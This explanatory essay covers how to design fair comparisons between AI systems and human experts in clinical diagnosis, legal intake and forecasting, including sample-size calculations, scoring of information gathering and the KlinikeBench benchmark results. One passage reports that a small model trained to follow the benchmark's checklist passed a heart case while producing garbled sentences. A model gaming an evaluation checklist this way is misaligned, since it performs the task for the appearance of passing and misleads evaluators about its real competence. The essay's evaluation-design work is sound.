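Patients get better at telling their story with practice. A tired woman whose first interviewer asked about her weight and dry skin, for example, may mention both to the next one without being asked. Researchers should therefore randomise whether the AI or the doctor goes first, and check whether the results hold when they count only first interviews. They can also avoid the problem by having two actors learn the same script and give one interview each, or by using a software patient that they reset between interviews.

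In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, AMIE always spoke with patients before their doctor did. The protocol had AMIE summarise each patient's story, invite corrections and then present them with possible diagnoses. A patient who has just read that her thyroid may be underactive is likely to ask her doctor about it. That is useful in a service meant to prepare patients for appointments, but in a comparison it passes the AI's judgement to the doctor. A crossed design has to withhold the AI's conclusions until both sides have recorded a diagnosis, though a supervising doctor may disclose them sooner in an emergency.

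Transcripts also show the interviewer's style, so a doctor may recognise an AI's long, polite questions and trust the answers less. The questions reveal what the interviewer suspected, as test orders do. "Do you feel the cold more than you used to?" suggests a thyroid problem whatever the patient replies. An assistant who doesn't know the diagnosis could turn each interview into a plain list of findings under fixed headings. But the assistant would then be choosing which findings matter, much as a vignette's writer does, so the researchers should try both transcripts and lists on some of the cases and see whether the scores differ.

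The hardest problem is that the diagnosis treated as correct may depend on who investigated. Suppose a doctor scans a woman who has pain after meals and finds gallstones. Her recorded diagnosis will be gallstones, and an AI that suggested acid reflux will be marked wrong, though many people have gallstones that never hurt. If the AI had been in charge, it might have tried an acid-reducing drug, and the recorded diagnosis might have been reflux. It would be fairer for a panel to decide the correct diagnosis after seeing everything either side found and how the patient did afterwards, without knowing who found what.

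### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the AI and the doctors are each right about 70% of the time and get different patients. The usual formula for the number of cases each side needs is:

cases per side = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the accuracy and d is the difference the study should be able to detect. The 7.85 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, the chance of detecting a real difference. For a 10-point difference, this gives 7.85 × 0.42 ÷ 0.01, or about 330 cases per side.

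Inflation is a difference between two differences, so an estimate of it combines the errors of four scores instead of two. Detecting an inflation of 10 points takes about 660 cases in each of the four cells, or 2,640 patients in total.

Using the same cases throughout reduces these numbers, because a case that is easy for one side is usually easy for the other. If r is the correlation between the two sides' results, the study needs only (1 − r) times as many cases. In MIRA's simulated hospital, MIRA and the board-certified physicians were both right on 225 of the 311 cases and both wrong on 20, which gives a correlation of about 0.28. With that correlation, 240 cases are enough to detect a 10-point difference. If all four scores have that same correlation with each other, 475 cases are enough to detect a 10-point inflation. One judge's results on two versions of a case are probably more strongly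 correlated than that, so fewer than 475 may be enough.

Nkansah and colleagues found a 25-point gap on 150 shared cases, with a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way. With separate cases, the margin would have been about 10 points. Some of the improvement comes from averaging the results of two physicians on 90 of the cases.

The next table shows what published studies could detect with the number of cases they had, assuming 70% accuracy and MIRA's correlation.

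| Comparison with physicians | Cases | Smallest difference (points) | Smallest inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nori and colleagues | 56 | 21 | 29 |
| Brodeur and colleagues, emergency cases | 76 | 18 | 25 |
| AMIE over three visits | 100 | 15 | 22 |
| Nkansah and colleagues | 150 | 13 | 18 |
| AMIE by text chat | 159 | 12 | 17 |
| McDuff and colleagues | 302 | 9 | 13 |
| MIRA | 311 | 9 | 12 |

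Several of these studies reported leads far larger than their smallest detectable difference, so they had enough cases to detect those leads. None would have had enough to detect an inflation of 10 points, even if it had run all four conditions.

The number of experts also matters. If doctors' true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of four doctors could easily be 10 points above or below the profession's average, no matter how many patients they saw. With 25 doctors, the margin falls to about 4 points. Goh and colleagues' two trials had the opposite problem, with 50 and 92 physicians but only six and five cases.

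The comment *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (*Nature Medicine*, July 2026) reviews eight of the best-known comparisons in its supplement, and concludes there that they show rapid progress in clinical reasoning but don't establish safety or effectiveness in real care. All eight used curated cases or had physicians work through a chat window or from a written or simulated record. Superintelligence usually means ability well beyond the best humans, so a test of it would need a stronger human baseline than these studies had. That baseline would have to include specialists in the diseases concerned, who can examine their patients in person and consult colleagues.

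### Scoring the gathering itself

A study should score the investigation separately from the diagnosis it leads to.

The most direct measure is the share of decisive findings each side obtains (q in the invented example). Clinicians who know the diagnosis decide before the test which findings a careful doctor would need to reach it and to rule out the dangerous alternatives. Counting all findings instead would reward people for asking many questions, even if they missed much of what the vignette contained, as Nendaz and colleagues' participants did.

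Yield per question shows how efficiently someone asks. One way to calculate it uses the probability of the correct diagnosis before and after each answer:

yield in bits = log₂(probability after ÷ probability before)

An answer that raises the chance of thyroid disease from 10% to 25% yields 1.3 bits, and one that leaves it at 10% yields none. The same outside judge should estimate these probabilities for both sides, because if interviewers estimated their own, an overconfident one would seem to learn a lot from every reply. Scoring questions by yield also undervalues some necessary ones. Asking a patient with heartburn whether the pain spreads to the arm usually adds little information, but a doctor who never asks will eventually miss a heart attack.

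A comparison should account for the cost and harm of tests, because ordering more of them can inflate accuracy when every patient has a disease to find, as in the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly coming back abnormal in a healthy person, 20 independent tests give that person a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A fair set of cases should therefore include patients with nothing seriously wrong.

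According to the *Nature Medicine* supplement, MIRA requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures and the physicians requested 38.3%. A study should also report how many of each side's requests were irrelevant, because someone who ordered everything would score 100% on this measure.

Researchers can also compare accuracy at the same cost, by giving both sides the same budget or testing each at several budgets. Microsoft's system diagnosed 5.6 percentage points more cases correctly at its most accurate setting than at its cheaper one, but cost $4,787 more per patient. That is about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis, which might be reasonable for a treatable cancer but not for a cold.

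Researchers can easily test whether a participant stopped gathering information at the right point. They record the participant's diagnosis, then show the rest of the file and ask again. If the answer changes from wrong to right, the participant stopped too early. To detect participants who keep ordering tests well after they have enough information, researchers can ask for a provisional diagnosis after every few questions.

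The comment lists two benchmarks that measure related skills. SCT-Bench tests judgments of how a new finding should change the likelihood of a diagnosis or the value of a treatment, and compares the answers with the spread of opinion in an expert panel. NOHARM counts harm from omissions as well as from actions. In its test of 31 models, up to 22.2% of cases had potential for severe harm, and safety correlated only moderately with scores on existing benchmarks.

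### KlinikeBench

In September, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined many of these ideas in one benchmark, *KlinikeBench*. Thirty-five clinicians from Canada and China wrote 333 cases. A language model plays the patient, and the model under test has 32 steps to ask questions, use clinical tools and record a diagnosis. To pass, it has to get the diagnosis right, make every required tool call, follow any rules about how to make them, and ask about every "must-ask" topic. A typical case has five required tools and four must-ask topics.

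| Model | Right diagnosis | All required tools used | Must-ask topics covered | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 44.1% | 89.9% | 29.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 39.3% | 88.0% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 53.2% | 73.5% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 84.4% | 8.7% | 78.3% | 3.6% |
| Average of all 31 | 73.6% | 27.9% | not reported | 13.4% |

Much of the gap between 90.7% and 29.4% arises because a model passes a case only if it meets every requirement. A model that uses each of five required tools 85% of the time will use all five in only 44% of cases. If it also covers each of four topics 90% of the time and gets 90.7% of diagnoses right, it will pass about 26% of cases, close to Claude Opus 5's result. A careful doctor might fail many of these cases too. Fang and colleagues tested no clinicians on them, so we can't tell from the 29.4% whether the models are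 worse than doctors.

The separate scores are more useful than the pass rate. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 are similar at diagnosis, but GPT-5.4 completes the required tools six times as often, which a diagnosis-only benchmark would not have shown.

But the scores measure adherence to a checklist more than information gained. A must-ask topic counts only if the model raises it. If the tired woman answers "Tell me more" by mentioning her weight, the model gets no credit for eliciting that information. The tool score depends only on whether the model called the tool, and many calls return nothing new. An order for a blood test, for example, may return only an acknowledgement. Counting the findings each model obtained would avoid both problems.

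Models can also learn to follow the checklist. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 1,235 successful consultations by stronger models. Its completion rate for the required tools rose from 3% to 33%, while its diagnostic accuracy rose from 26% to 39%. After further training, it passed one heart case that GPT-6 Astra also passed, even though it produced garbled sentences that would have alarmed a real patient.

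The model that plays the patient can also change the score. On 50 of the cases, Claude Sonnet 5 passed 8% when GPT-5.4-mini played the patient and 24% when GPT-5.4 did. Fang and colleagues report that the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, but a comparison with doctors depends on the size of the gap between doctors and the model, so researchers should run it with more than one simulated patient.

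The number of steps allowed can also have a large effect. Raising the limit to 45 increased Grok 4.7's pass rate on the same 50 cases from 22% to 50%, almost entirely because the model used more of the required tools. Its diagnostic accuracy stayed at 78%. With no limit, it passed only 30%, so some of the increase was probably due to chance.

KlinikeBench also includes a version in which models receive the patient's history all at once. GPT-5.4 scored 12.9 points higher when it had to hold the conversation, whereas DeepSeek-v4-pro fell from 63.9% to 29.4%. DeepSeek covered 87.8% of the must-ask topics, so failure to ask was probably not its main problem. GPT-5.4 may have gained because the supplied version gave only the complaint, history, medicines, allergies and family history, while a model holding the conversation could look for other findings. In a crossed design, the vignette should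 contain what a good investigation could have found. Otherwise, a model may score higher in conversation only because the vignette left out useful findings.

### What papers have to report

Readers can't judge a comparison without knowing what information each side received. Medical journals use reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a paper must state. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, ask for the sources of the data, any processing before the test, how the researchers handled missing data, and why they left anything out. Under this guideline, a study that evaluates a model must also define the input it would receive in use, say what should happen when that input is poor or missing, and state how much expertise its users need.

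*Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) covers research on chatbots that answer health questions. It requires researchers to report the full prompts and their sources, all of the chatbot's responses, whether each prompt had its own session, the standard for a correct answer, and how they chose the sample size. The checklist doesn't apply to randomised trials. Studies of diagnostic accuracy have a separate guideline, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025).

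A paper could satisfy either of the first two checklists and still omit the details that matter most here: who gathered the facts in a case, whether that person knew the diagnosis, and what the human participants could look up. TRIPOD-LLM covers how the researchers compared the model with humans, but not these details. STREAM, the standard for chemical and biological evaluations, does cover the humans' time and resources. Adding the three missing details to the medical checklists would take three lines.

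Compliance is a bigger obstacle. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, a review of 246 papers in radiology, found that 41.1% reported their full prompts and 26.0% reported none. If a study puts its written cases in the prompt but doesn't publish the prompt, readers can't check what the model was told.

### A clinic

Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* mentions a review in which only 5% of studies of language models in health care used real patient data. One way to run the design with real patients is for a clinic to invite every adult who books an urgent appointment, so that most cases are ordinary and some patients turn out to have nothing wrong. The researchers also recruit a group from a referral clinic to test hard cases, and report the two groups' results separately.

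Each patient has a 20-minute interview with the AI and another with a doctor on the same day, in random order. Both interviewers can read the patient's record and use reference works. The doctor examines the patient, and a nurse carries out any examination the AI requests and types in the result. Both order tests from the same menu. The laboratory runs every blood test that either side orders on a single sample, but each side receives only the results it ordered. Scans go ahead only if the treating doctor considers them justified, and the study records which ones the AI requested.

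A supervisor reads the interviews as they happen and can intervene. Both sides record a diagnosis and a plan by the end of the day, or when their last result comes back. The treating doctor then sees everything. Eight weeks later, a panel settles the diagnosis, and a doctor who hasn't seen either side's answer writes a vignette from the findings available at the cut-off. Other doctors and a fresh session of the AI diagnose each case from its vignette and from the other side's interview.

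The study should also track patients' outcomes, although finding out whether AI-led care improves their health would require a randomised trial. Better record-keeping is not enough to show that patients benefit, as Ranji notes in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, an AI support system improved the recording of diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't reduce treatment failures.

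Recruitment would be slow. The Boston study of AMIE took from April to November to complete 100 conversations at a practice with about 40,000 patients, and the researchers doubled the payment to $50 partway through because too few people were signing up. At that pace, a study of 475 patients would take nearly three years at one clinic, or about seven months at five.

### A legal intake

Real legal clients are harder to use because their affairs are confidential and two rounds of advice could confuse them, so the next protocol uses actors. Each actor learns what a client like Dana knows and wrongly believes, and brings a folder of papers to hand over only if the interviewer asks. Dana's actor has her rental contract and the letter about the carpet, and mentions the withheld rent only if asked about payments. Two actors play each client, one interviewed by the AI and the other by a legal aid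 lawyer, and they switch interviewers from case to case.

The lawyer and the AI each have 30 minutes with the client, the same intake form, and the same legal databases with the same cutoff date. Each can then send the landlord one request for documents. A researcher holds the landlord's file. Each writes a memo that states the facts, what is still missing, the advice and the next step. In the curated version, other lawyers and the AI write the memo without an interview, from a one-page statement of facts with the relevant papers attached.

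Three experienced lawyers should agree beforehand on the decisive facts and on which advice is acceptable. Their answers would be a better reference than court outcomes, which depend on what the original lawyer found. Most cases should be routine disputes over deposits, benefits and unpaid wages, including some in which the client has no claim. In a smaller group, the client should be mistaken about what the dispute is about. Graders should count a missed deadline separately, because a polished memo can't make up for it.

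With 240 clients, the lawyers' interviews alone would take 120 hours, which a few legal aid offices could share.

### A live forecasting tournament

In a forecasting tournament, the AI and the human experts receive the same questions at noon on Monday and lock their forecasts at noon on Thursday, so neither can use later news. All the questions are still open, which avoids leakage of the answers. Both sides can search the web, read data, phone people and revise until the deadline. The organisers take half the questions from businesses and public bodies that need the answers, even if the answers look obvious, and choose the other half to be difficult.

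The organisers remove market prices from the questions and block prediction markets, but news articles will still quote odds, so they log every page that either side opens. They also score the market price at noon on Thursday as a competitor, so that anyone can see who did better than copying it.

To separate searching from judging, each side also submits up to ten sources per question, without a probability or any market odds. A journalist assembles a third set of ten. On Thursday afternoon, other forecasters and fresh sessions of the AI forecast from each set without web access. This part has an unavoidable flaw, since people who follow the news will already know some of the relevant information, and the models may too.

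The number of questions needed depends on how much the difference between the two sides' Brier scores varies from question to question. If the standard deviation of that difference is 0.10, detecting an average difference of 0.02 takes about 200 questions, roughly twice the 99 that bots and Pros shared in Metaculus's spring tournament. Ten questions about the same election provide much less evidence than ten unrelated questions, because one surprise would decide them all.

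### When a written case is enough

Experts' time is the main cost. Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025), working at the US Food and Drug Administration, consider statistically powered studies with several experts impractical for large numbers of cases or models (*Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare*). Physicians in Goh and colleagues' study spent about nine minutes on a vignette. If an interview takes 30 minutes, the two human scores needed to measure inflation would take about 310 hours of doctors' time for 475 cases. AI consultations cost very little by comparison, at about $0.30 per case for Claude Opus 5 and $1.09 for GPT-6 Astra in KlinikeBench.

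A cheaper test can sometimes show that the AI is ahead. The AI gathers its own information, while the experts only read vignettes. If experts do no better when they gather the information themselves than when they receive a complete file, S(H, H) is no higher than S(c, H), so an AI whose S(A, A) is above S(c, H) is also ahead end to end. In the invented example, the AI that obtained the decisive finding in 80% of cases scored 0.78, above the expert's 0.75 on vignettes, so the hospital could skip the doctors' interviews. The AI that obtained it in 60% scored 0.66, so the hospital would have to run the interviews to settle the comparison.

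The shortcut fails if the vignette leaves out what experts would notice in person, or if the AI's simulated patient is more forthcoming than a real one. Researchers can check for both problems by having experts interview a few dozen of the same patients.

A vignette study is enough by itself for second opinions, contract reviews and other jobs that start from a prepared file. It also takes few resources to compare many models this way, although the ranking may change once the models have to ask questions. Garcia and colleagues cite an experiment in which models' scores on exam questions didn't predict their scores on the same material in conversation.

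Researchers who run a vignette study should claim only what they tested. For Goh and colleagues' diagnostic trial, that might be: "On six written cases that clinicians had prepared from real patients, GPT-4 scored higher than 50 physicians who had the same text and their usual references. We did not test whether GPT-4 or the physicians could have obtained the findings in those cases." To claim that GPT-4 diagnoses better than doctors, they would also need to test both on interviewing patients. If they publish the complete files behind their vignettes, with patients' identifying details removed, another team can load the files into a gatekeeper and test the information gathering.
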